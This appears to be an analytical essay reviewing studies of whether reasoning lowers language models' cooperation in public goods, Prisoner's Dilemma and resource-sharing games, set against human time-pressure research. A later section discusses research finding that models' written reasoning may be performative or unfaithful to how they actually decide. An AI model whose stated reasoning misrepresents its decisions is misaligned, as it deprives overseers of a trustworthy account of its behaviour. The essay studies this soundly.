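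GPT-4o stopped contributing when others took advantage of it, even though nobody asked it to reason in this experiment. Its default is therefore to start by cooperating and then respond to what the group does, which is less naive than giving unconditionally. This also means a fall in cooperation isn't by itself a sign of deliberation.

### Seven agents and a choice of rules

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar divide between standard and reasoning models in a more elaborate game, which they adapted from a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Seven agents played 15 rounds, each with three stages:

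1. Each agent joins one of two institutions. Members of one can reward and punish each other, and members of the other can't.
2. Each agent decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into its institution's pool, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and shares among the members.
3. In the institution with sanctions, members see what the others contributed and can spend up to 20 further tokens. A token spent on a reward adds one token to the recipient's payoff, and a token spent on punishment removes three.

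Each agent could see its own history for the last five rounds and an anonymous record of what everyone else had done. The program reshuffled the labels every round, so an agent could respond to the group but couldn't build a relationship with any one member. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

Because members share only their own institution's pool, the return on a contribution depends on how many agents have joined. The giver gets back 0.23 per token in the full group of seven and 0.8 in a group of two. An agent alone in an institution gets back 1.6, so even a purely self-interested agent should contribute everything in that case.

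| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Standard | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | Standard | 14.88 | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 14.34 | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.24 | 51% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.39 | 69% | 39.83 |

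OpenAI's o3-mini fell between GPT-4o and o1-preview at every level of effort. People in the 2006 experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. An agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes anything. o1-mini earned slightly less than 40 because punishments destroy tokens. DeepSeek-V3 contributed dependably here but almost always defected in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model's default behavior evidently depends on the game.

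Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models by how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds:

| Pattern | What happened | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Increasingly cooperative | Contributions rose or stayed high | Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| Increasingly defecting | Contributions declined, eventually to zero | o1-mini |
| No change | Contributions stayed at a fixed level, such as 10 tokens | o3-mini at low and medium effort |
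| Unstable | Contributions swung between high and low | o1-preview, o3-mini at high effort |

Only o1-mini closely matches the claim in their paper's subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders". At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about half of its tokens and rarely gave 5 or fewer. About half of o1-preview's contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, but another 44% were 15 or more. The clearer result is that every standard model sustained cooperation, while none of the reasoning models did so reliably.

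Most models played the game only five times, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort played it just once because of the cost. A run with o1-preview cost $55.49, compared with $0.28 for Llama. Each run contains 105 contribution decisions, but they aren't independent, because all seven agents react to the same history. A second run might have looked quite different for a model that swings between extremes.

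The researchers also varied the rules for Llama and o1-mini. Llama contributed about 94% of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5, although each contributed token adds only 0.2 to the group's total at the lower multiplier and 1.5 at the higher one. One would expect that kind of insensitivity from a habit. o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.39 to 1.43 when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, even though the higher multiplier reduces the giver's loss on each token and increases the group's gain. The researchers ran each variation only once, so this drop could easily be noise.

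### The reasons the models wrote down

Each agent had to state its reasons along with every decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these statements into 15 categories, and a statement could belong to more than one. When the decision was how much to contribute, the increasingly cooperative models and the increasingly defecting one gave very different reasons:

| Stated reason | Increasingly cooperative | Increasingly defecting |
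|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Nash equilibrium or similar game theory | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Benefiting from others without contributing | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Any economic reason | 86.4% | 92.0% |

Surprisingly, the cooperative models gave economic reasons almost as often as o1-mini did (last row), most commonly to maximise their payoff. Llama, for example, wrote that contributing 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". That is wrong within a single round, because in a group of seven a contributed token returns less than one token to its giver. It could be right over several rounds if generous contributions attract rewards or encourage others to give, and Llama mentioned that possibility too.

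By contrast, o1-mini wrote that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride". It had chosen the institution without sanctions and reasoned that nothing there would make the others contribute more. So both models were trying to earn tokens but disagreed about whether contributing would achieve that. This fits the view that calculation erodes cooperation, though some of the cooperation may have rested on a mistake about the payoffs.

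These statements warrant caution. GPT-4o was both the classifier and one of the models studied, and the "increasingly defecting" column describes only o1-mini. OpenAI's reasoning models also deliberate before they write the text that users see, so the reasons o1-mini gave are at best a summary of how it reached the decision.

The prompts raise a more serious difficulty for the second view. The standard models also had to write reasons, and in the main experiment they did so before deciding. The prompt for choosing an institution included the instruction to "reason deeply". In Li and Shirado's test, writing out steps cut GPT-4o's cooperation by about two-thirds, but here GPT-4o wrote its reasons every time and never contributed as little as five tokens. Differences between the games could explain this, including repeated rounds, sanctions and the option of a partial contribution. Still, writing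 out reasons isn't enough on its own to turn a standard model into a free-rider.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tried describing the game as a community project in which members invest. Llama's contributions barely changed, but the share of o1-mini's contributions at or below five tokens fell from 69% to 46%. The researchers conclude that the wording didn't alter the basic pattern. The gap between the two models did remain, but a fall of a third is not trivial. The new prompts also asked for the decision before the reasons, so the community project description may not have caused the fall. This test, too, was run only once.

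### Where the idea comes from

Li and Shirado adapted their title from Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), whose *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* reports ten studies of people playing economic games. People who decided more quickly cooperated more. This correlation could have many explanations, so in two of the studies the researchers tried to control how long people took. Participants played one anonymous round of a public goods game in groups of four. Some had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among the people who followed these instructions, the hurried ones contributed more.

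According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people learn to cooperate without thinking because cooperation usually benefits them in everyday life, and they carry the habit into laboratory games where it doesn't. Deliberation gives them a chance to notice the difference. The hypothesis also allows for selfish habits in people whose daily lives reward selfishness, but it predicts that deliberation will never make someone more generous in a one-shot game where keeping the money always earns more.

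In the preprint, Li and Shirado suggest that models may have acquired their habits much as people do. Developers train chatbots on human feedback, which rewards helpful and considerate answers, just as parents and teachers reward children for sharing. This could plausibly explain why the models are conciliatory by default, but Li and Shirado did not test it.

They also speculate that the greed comes from a competitive outlook that models may have inherited. Some of the techniques behind reasoning models, they argue, grew out of work on beating human experts at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The published paper shifts the emphasis to the tests that developers use to train and evaluate reasoning models, such as board games and academic exams. This explanation is less convincing, because one candidate's correct answer in an exam doesn't lower another candidate's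 marks. A model could also free-ride in the cooperation games without a competitive outlook, just by comparing the payoffs correctly and preferring the larger one.

### What happened when psychologists repeated the experiment

The human evidence has become much weaker since 2012. The problem is that the original researchers, Rand, Greene and Nowak, excluded people who missed the ten-second limit, about half of those told to hurry.

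Excluding people who miss the deadline can make time pressure appear to increase generosity when it has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and contribute 60% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and contribute 40%. Suppose also that time pressure doesn't change what anyone gives. Only the quick people meet the deadline, so the researchers record an average of 60% under time pressure. In the other condition, nearly everyone waits the required ten seconds, so the average across both types is about 50%. The hurried group therefore appears about ten points more generous.

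Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, set out to settle the question with 21 laboratories in 12 countries and 3,596 participants. They repeated one of the two time-pressure experiments, using a plan that David Rand, the first author of the original paper, had helped to design. They then analysed the data in both ways:

| Difference in contributions, hurried minus delayed | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
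|---|---|---|
| Only people who obeyed the time limit | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |
| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |

The researchers found a clear effect of time pressure, much like the original one, when they excluded people who missed the time limit, but the effect vanished when they included everyone. They conclude that this is the pattern selection bias would produce if time pressure had no effect.

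The comparison that includes everyone has a weakness too. About 66% of the people in the hurried condition missed the deadline, so many of them may not really have been hurried, which would dilute a real effect. The instructions raised the share of people who decided within ten seconds by about 27 points, from 7.5% to 34%. Dividing −0.37 by 0.27 gives a rough estimate of −1.4 points for the effect on people whose speed the instructions changed. That is still close to zero, but the same correction makes the margin of error nearly four times as large, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

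Rand's own 2016 meta-analysis, which pooled 51 studies with 15,850 participants, provides better evidence for the hypothesis. As Bouwmeester and colleagues summarise it, the analysis separated games in which defecting always earns the most from games in which cooperating can be in a player's own interest. Encouraging intuition was associated with more cooperation in the first kind, where the social heuristics hypothesis predicts it. However, the results varied widely across studies, and many studies found no significant effect on their own.

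Other experiments suggest that people don't all share the same first impulse. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that hurrying people made them more cooperative when the instructions presented the game as a competition, but not when the instructions used the standard cooperative wording. *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs* reports that, in the simpler of two statistical models, people who took about 32 seconds contributed roughly 19% less than people who took about 3 seconds. The pattern depended on how much a person already cared about others. These response-time results are correlations, so they don't show that taking longer caused anyone to give less.

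*Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* found a small effect in the opposite direction. People chose generously 36.5% of the time when hurried and 41.1% when they had longer, but the difference disappeared in both attempts to replicate it. These results count equally against the theories that everyone is automatically generous and that everyone is automatically selfish.

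Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, argue that a ten-second limit is too long to capture first reactions. In two experiments using extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion, they found that spontaneous reactions tended to be selfish. They suggest that cooperation appears only after a little deliberation. If they are right, a person who decides in eight seconds is already past the first reaction that the 2012 experiments set out to measure.

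### Is written reasoning like taking longer to decide?

A person who waits ten seconds and a model that writes 15 steps both do more work before answering, but they have little else in common. Time pressure interrupts a person's thinking, whereas a model that gives a one-word answer has still processed the whole prompt and just hasn't written any intermediate text. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4o's immediate answer corresponds to a human gut reaction or to the slightly later stage at which Capraro and Cococcioni think cooperation begins.

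Human response times are also a poor measure of deliberation. Someone may take 30 seconds because they are calculating, torn between two options or distracted. In the multi-laboratory experiment, participants read about the payoffs on one screen and saw the timer only on the next, so even those who were rushed could have thought about their decision beforehand. Researchers can at least read the steps a model writes, which become part of the text its answer depends on, but counting those steps doesn't measure what they contain.

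o1 and GPT-4o differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Li and Shirado's step-by-step test is closer to the human experiments because it uses a single model. It has a mild version of the selection problem in the 2012 analysis, which dropped people who missed the deadline. When GPT-4o returned the wrong number of steps, Li and Shirado discarded the answer and asked again. But they describe this as occasional, and discarding a few answers could not produce a fall of 63 points.

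That figure is also several times larger than the biggest difference in the human experiments. Li and Shirado acknowledge that research on people has produced mixed results, but they still describe the models' behavior as mirroring a human pattern. That pattern may not exist, so the comparison lends their findings little support. But the failure to replicate it in people doesn't weaken their findings on GPT-4o, which come from trials of the model itself.

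The models also depart from the social heuristics hypothesis about humans, which predicts that deliberation favours whatever earns a person the most in their situation. That can mean cooperating when the same people will meet again. Yet groups of o1 rarely contributed in the ten-round experiment and earned considerably less than they could have, even though they were told in the prompt after every round that they would play together again.

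## The view that the content of the reasoning decides

The o1 players kept free-riding although their prompt mentioned future rounds. On the third view, we should examine what the model reasons about in such a case rather than how long it reasons. A model deliberates by working out what follows from a goal, a time horizon and some beliefs about the other players. It can do this equally well whether the goal is to get the most points this round or over a hundred rounds.

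### One payoff table, several answers

SCoT can help in the Battle of the Sexes because the best response there depends on the partner's move. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player defects whatever it predicts its partner will do.

A player that cares only about its own points does best by defecting in a single round, but it can earn more by cooperating if the players will meet again. In Akata and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 8 points each, mutual defection earns 5 each, and a lone defector gets 10. Suppose the partner cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. Cooperating in this round and the next earns 8 + 8 = 16 points, while defecting in both earns 10 + 5 = 15, and every further round widens the gap by 3 points.

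The player's beliefs about the partner matter as much as the horizon. A selfish player should always defect against a partner who cooperates no matter what, which earns it 10 points a round, and should also defect against one who always defects. Looking ahead favors cooperation only if the player thinks its move will affect what the partner does later.

A player can also ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The player then compares only two outcomes, 8 points each if both cooperate and 5 points each if neither does, so cooperating is better even in a single round. One objection is that the partner's choice doesn't depend on the player's, so other outcomes are possible. The question is better understood as a moral test than as a prediction, and it doesn't suit every game. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, the players get nothing if both insist on their favorite option or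 both give way.

### Eighty rounds of memory

Most of the evidence on what models reason about in long games comes from *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. In the prompt, each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and the goal was the highest total payoff in the long run. The prompt also instructed each player to reason briefly, in at most 500 words, before moving. It would be hard to write a prompt with a goal and horizon more favorable to cooperation.

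The study covered seven open models and four games, with three runs of each setting:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as Li and Shirado's.
- In the public goods game, three players each had one point to keep or contribute, and the pool grew by half before they shared it. A contributor got back half a point.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 points and the other loses 2. Two claims of 5 earn 5 points each, but a claim of 4 against 5 earns 6, and the same temptation continues down to 2. Cooperating means claiming 5.
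- In the Trust Game, mutual cooperation earns 10 points each and mutual defection 4 each. As Liu and colleagues describe the payoffs, only one of the two players gains by defecting against a cooperator, so it isn't a social dilemma in the strict sense.

Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These are some of the cooperation rates, including a few from combinations that held up:

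| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Trust Game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral 7B, Trust Game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
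| Gemma 3 12B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues call the decline a "memory curse", a label that covers both collapses and small dips. When the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation fell by more than 20 points in 15 of the 18 cases. The other three all involve Mistral 7B, whose cooperation in the Trust Game fell by only 3 points. The effect also depends heavily on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated once they could see any history, and Llama 3.3's cooperation was steady in three games but collapsed in the fourth.

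The results with no visible history are some of the best evidence for the third view, although Liu and colleagues give them little weight. A player that can't see past moves can't reward or punish them, so a selfish player should defect however many rounds remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the seven models cooperated between 87% and 100% of the time when they answered without reasoning, and between 3% and 82% when they reasoned. With one round visible, reasoning no longer lowered cooperation, and all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time. The instruction to reason was the same in both conditions, but the players had a record to reason about only in the second.

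Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer record does harm because an occasional stray defection provokes a retaliation, and both moves then stay in the prompt. If players see only the last two rounds, the exchange drops out of the prompt two rounds after it ends, but if they see the last 80, it stays for 80 rounds, along with every retaliation that followed.

Some of the written reasoning fits this account. In the Trust Game, with two rounds visible, Gemma switched to cooperating to break up a run of defections. With 80 rounds visible, it wrote in round 256 that "no change in strategy is warranted given the opponent's unwavering behavior". The opponent was another copy of Gemma, which presumably saw the same record and drew the same conclusion. GPT-OSS-20B, playing the public goods game with 20 rounds visible, resolved to contribute only after both other players had contributed together,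 so nobody would start contributing if all three followed that rule.

Liu and colleagues also put players with different amounts of memory in the same game. In the Trust Game, the player who saw 2 rounds cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points more often than the partner who saw 80, depending on the model. In the public goods game, one short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B contributed 37.7% of the time, while the two long-memory copies in its group contributed 5.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe long-memory players as spreading distrust through the group, but this doesn't fit Llama 4 Scout, whose groups cooperated more when they mixed short and long memories (about 90%) than when every player had a short memory (82.6%).

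### Changing what the record contains

A longer history also means a longer prompt, and models may simply handle long prompts badly. To find out, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game but replaced the oldest ones with invented records of mutual cooperation. In the most extreme version, only the last two rounds were real:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | Only 2 real rounds visible |
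|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

Since the prompt was just as long, its length can't explain the original collapse. The last column, which comes from the main experiment, also shows that all five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds in the prompt than with no older rounds, so a long memory can support cooperation, depending on what it contains.

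The effect faded as Liu and colleagues put more of the real history back. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, Gemma and Llama 4 Scout were back to about 11%. In the Traveler's Dilemma, they also tested an invented history that mixed rounds of full cooperation with rounds in which both players made the lowest claim. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation was 3.1% under this mixed history, compared with 41.8% under a purely cooperative invented one. Llama 3.3 claimed the maximum in every round under both.

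The models may still be reasoning well about what they see. A player has good grounds to expect more cooperation from a partner whose record shows 78 cooperative moves, and to protect itself from one whose record shows 78 defections. But each copy treats the other's caution as evidence of hostility, and the record then gives neither much reason to try cooperating again.

### The same games without written reasoning

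Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked for only a move. They report that this generally weakened the memory curse, but their supporting table shows only the game in which reasoning did each model the most harm, which exaggerates the effect. Across all the games, with 80 rounds visible, models cooperated less with reasoning than without it in 17 of the 28 combinations and more in four, while reasoning made no difference in the other seven.

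| 80 rounds visible | Move only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Trust Game | 100% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 85.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Traveler's Dilemma | 100% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B, public goods | 100% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, public goods | 0.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Traveler's Dilemma | 66.6% | 100% |

Many of the 17 reductions are slight, and only five exceed 20 points. Still, reasoning seems to make models more sensitive to a long record. When the visible record grew from 2 rounds to 80, cooperation fell by more than 20 points in 15 combinations with reasoning and in eight without it. Six of those eight involve the two GPT-OSS models. OpenAI trained them to reason before answering, so they may have deliberated even when the prompt asked for only a move.

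Liu and colleagues take the runs without reasoning as evidence that models have an intuitive tendency to cooperate. That describes Llama 3.3 well in most settings, but not Gemma. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed nothing to the public good at eight of the nine history lengths, so the written reasoning is what got it to contribute.

The results without reasoning are also much less stable. Mistral's cooperation in the Trust Game was 2.9% with 5 rounds visible, 72.8% with 40 and 44.9% with 80, and the standard deviations for the last two are close to 40 points. Llama 4 Scout's 66.6% in the table above has a standard deviation of 46.9 points, as two runs of nearly full cooperation and one of almost none would produce. With three runs per setting, such averages are poor predictors of the next run.

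The results for three visible rounds look odd too. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed to the public good only when three rounds were visible, and then 79.2% of the time. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 0.7% of the time with two rounds visible, 99.3% with three and 0% with five. The 79.2% and 99.3% are close to the figures from the runs with reasoning (71.0% and 95.9%), so some results may be in the wrong column.

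### What if everyone did that?

In an older experiment, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a single sentence to try to change what models reason about. *Cooperate or Collapse* describes their simulation, GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a natural resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then the agents see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit.

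If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the group can fish all year and each agent ends with 120 tons. If each catches 20, the lake is empty after a month and each agent ends with only 20 tons. Even a selfish agent should therefore hold back if it thinks the others will too, and the prompt set long-run income as the goal. Yet most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested ruined the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 53.3% of runs across fishing and two similar scenarios.

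Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models' reasoning left out what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a consideration that philosophers and psychologists call universalization. To encourage it, they added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. On average across the scenarios, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent's total gain rose by 29 units. The original prompt already contained "Let's think step-by-step", so the improvement came from changing what the models reasoned about.

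Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per model, compared with the original five. Here is how many months the lake lasted in both studies, without and with the added sentence:

| Model | Piatti and colleagues | Curvo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 6.7 |
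| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 → 8.0 | 2.0 → 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 |

GPT-4o mini, which Piatti and colleagues hadn't tested, lasted 12 months with the sentence and 1 month without it. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo lasted the full year with or without it. The sentence therefore helped a middle group of models, which failed without it but were good enough to use it. All of these models are old now, and the stronger ones of that time already managed the lake without help.

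It is less clear that universalization caused the improvement, because the sentence also gives the agents the sustainable limit, which many of the models may have been unable to work out. In separate tests, Piatti and colleagues found that models that calculated the limit more accurately also kept the resource going for longer.

GPT-4o's catch supports the same explanation. It fished too little without the sentence, getting only about 59% of the possible yield, but caught more and reached 98% when the sentence was added. Curvo and colleagues found nearly the same jump. A moral reminder about what would happen if everyone took too much is unlikely to make a cautious agent take more, but being told exactly how much is safe could easily do so. A version of the prompt that gave only the number would help distinguish the two explanations.

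Curvo and colleagues also tested a mathematically equivalent story in which the agents shared a house and had to spend effort removing trash to keep it livable. Eight of 11 models kept the house livable for the full year, compared with three of 12 that lasted the year in the original fishing version. Llama 2 13B, which the universalization sentence hadn't helped at all, was one of the eight. The researchers suggest that models may treat losses differently from gains, or may have learned the custom of taking turns at household chores. Changing the story changed the outcome without any new instruction to reason more or to think about everyone else.

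### Do the written reasons cause the choice?

The third view assumes that models act on the reasoning they write, but they may instead choose a move first and then write reasons to suit it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these possibilities as two routes from the prompt to the answer: either information passes through the written reasoning, or the model answers directly from the prompt and the reasoning justifies the answer after the fact. The same text could accompany either route, so reading it isn't enough to tell which one the model took.

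This is a problem for one of Liu and colleagues' main arguments, which rests on counting words. They compiled a list of forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", and a list of terms for dwelling on past moves or avoiding risk, such as "retaliate" and "pattern". With 80 rounds visible, the forward-looking share of all matches was 0.504 in the combinations where cooperation held up and 0.340 in those where it declined. In a second count, with different lists, GPT-OSS-20B's use of cooperative words fell by 57% between 2 and 80 visible rounds, and its use of defensive words fell slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models lose their cooperative intent rather than becoming more suspicious.

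The lists make that conclusion hard to assess. The forward-looking list includes "win-win" and the beginnings of phrases like "maintain cooperation" and "mutual cooperation", which a model is likely to write whenever it has decided to cooperate, whatever its reasons. The other list includes "consistently", but in one of the paper's examples of stable cooperation, Llama 4 Scout writes that both players have "consistently" made the highest claim. The counts may therefore partly measure the choice they are supposed to explain. Similar doubts apply to the reasons that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collected from free-riders.

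Research on other tasks gives reason for caution about whether written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer, but doesn't settle the question. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares what nine open models wrote on seven reasoning benchmarks with internal signs of the answer they were heading for. The models had often settled on an answer before the text reached it, and kept writing reasoning afterwards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models relied on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, but also notes findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. Research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning, so a result from one setting may not apply to another.

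The runs without reasoning suggest that whether a model needs written reasoning to make its choice depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time whether or not it reasoned, so the text may have played no part in the choice. In the Trust Game, it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it, so the text, or at least the request for it, made a large difference. These results don't show which part of the text mattered, or whether the model's stated reasons were the ones that led to its choice. The title of *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) indicates that a model's reasoning can influence its answer without the model acknowledging it.

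*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who use written reasoning as evidence check whether it reflects how the model decides. One sign is that targeted changes to the text reliably alter the answer. In a repeated game, a researcher could replace a paragraph about future rounds with one about past defections, let the model continue from there, and see whether its move changes.

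Liu and colleagues tried something more ambitious and changed the model's habits of reasoning through training. They collected reasoning that several models had written in the public goods game and had Llama 3.3 score it for how forward-looking, coherent and specific it was. After further filtering for forward-looking words and removing near-duplicates, they trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 examples. Then they tested it on all four games, three of which had played no part in the training:

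| 80 rounds visible | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100% | 14.7 |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100% | 65.2 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 |

The gains are large, but 98% of the selected examples ended in a decision to cooperate. Liu and colleagues didn't select examples by action, so as not to teach the model what to choose, but their filters favored the vocabulary of cooperation, which had nearly the same effect. Mistral was trained on roughly 1,700 examples of a player cooperating and about 35 of a player defecting. It may have learned to look ahead and cooperated as a result, or it may have learned to cooperate and to write the sort of text that usually accompanies cooperation.

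Liu and colleagues point to the untrained games as evidence that Mistral learned more than a particular answer. They argue that the options have different labels there, but in the prompts they print, the cooperative option is "A0" in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, just as it was in training. The Traveler's Dilemma is the real test, because "A0" is the lowest claim there and the cooperative choice is "A3". A model that had merely learned to write "A0" would have done worse in that game, whereas Mistral did far better. (It wasn't entirely reliable. At some other history lengths, between 12% and 25% of runs ended in a race to the lowest claim.)

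The Traveler's Dilemma result thus rules out the crudest explanation, but a general habit of cooperating would produce it just as well as a habit of looking ahead. One way to distinguish them would be to ask the trained model for a move without any reasoning. If it still cooperated, its cooperation would not depend on the written reasoning. Another would be to have it play a single round after telling it that no more will follow. A model that had learned to look ahead would then have no selfish reason to cooperate, while one that had simply learned to cooperate would still do so.

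## Whether reasoning itself causes the drop

When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on forward-looking reasoning, they changed its weights, which can affect all of its behavior. We therefore can't tell how much of any change in its cooperation came from the reasoning alone. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1, which is some of the main evidence that deliberation reduces cooperation, has the same weakness.

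### What a clean test holds fixed

A clean test would give one model the same prompt every time and change only how much it deliberates before it moves. It would also include a condition with no written reasoning at all, because comparing a little reasoning with a lot can miss a change that happens at the very start. These are the main comparisons, roughly from the least clean to the cleanest:

| Comparison | Weights | Prompt | Remaining problem |
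|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini | Different | Same | The models come from different companies |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Different | Same | OpenAI released them seven months apart |
| GPT-4o with and without written steps | Same | Different | The steps come with a form to fill in |
| o3-mini at three levels of effort | Same | Same | No setting without reasoning |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking off and on | Probably the same | Same | It may still write out reasoning with thinking off |
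| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on | Same | Same | It may still write out reasoning with thinking off |

Models with different weights can cooperate at very different rates even when none of them reasons step by step. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. In those ten games, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%. All four figures come from models run without step-by-step reasoning. Across all 25 models, who developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

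An ordinary new release can thus move cooperation by 10 or 20 points in either direction. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 79 points between GPT-4o and o1. Training changes unrelated to reasoning probably don't account for all of that drop, but they could account for a good part of it.

### One model with thinking off and on

Li and Shirado ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on identical prompts with its extended thinking mode off and on. They did the same with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. DeepSeek's two models are a less clean pair, because R1 is a separate reasoning model and not a mode of V3, but V3's results matter for another reason. Each figure comes from 100 trials:

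| Model | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's Dilemma: trials with cooperation | Public goods game: trials with a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 41.0% | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32.1% | 96 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 50.0% | 100 | 64 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0 | 0 |

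In the two social dilemmas, thinking made Claude only slightly less cooperative. Li and Shirado count both drops as statistically significant, but each depends on a handful of trials. An exact test, which suits such small counts better than the approximation they used, gives a p-value of about 0.12 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.06 for the public goods game. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if thinking had no effect.) Across both games, Claude defected in 1 of 200 trials without thinking and 11 of 200 with it. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time, so the effect is probably real.

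The drop is clearer in the dictator game, where the amount given fell from 41 points to 32. But a model that had used reasoning to maximize its own payoff would have given nothing and defected in both dilemmas.

With thinking on, Qwen3-30B never cooperated in either dilemma. In the dictator game, the average and spread of its gifts suggest that it gave nothing in about four out of five trials and close to half of its points in the rest. With thinking off, it split the points evenly every time.

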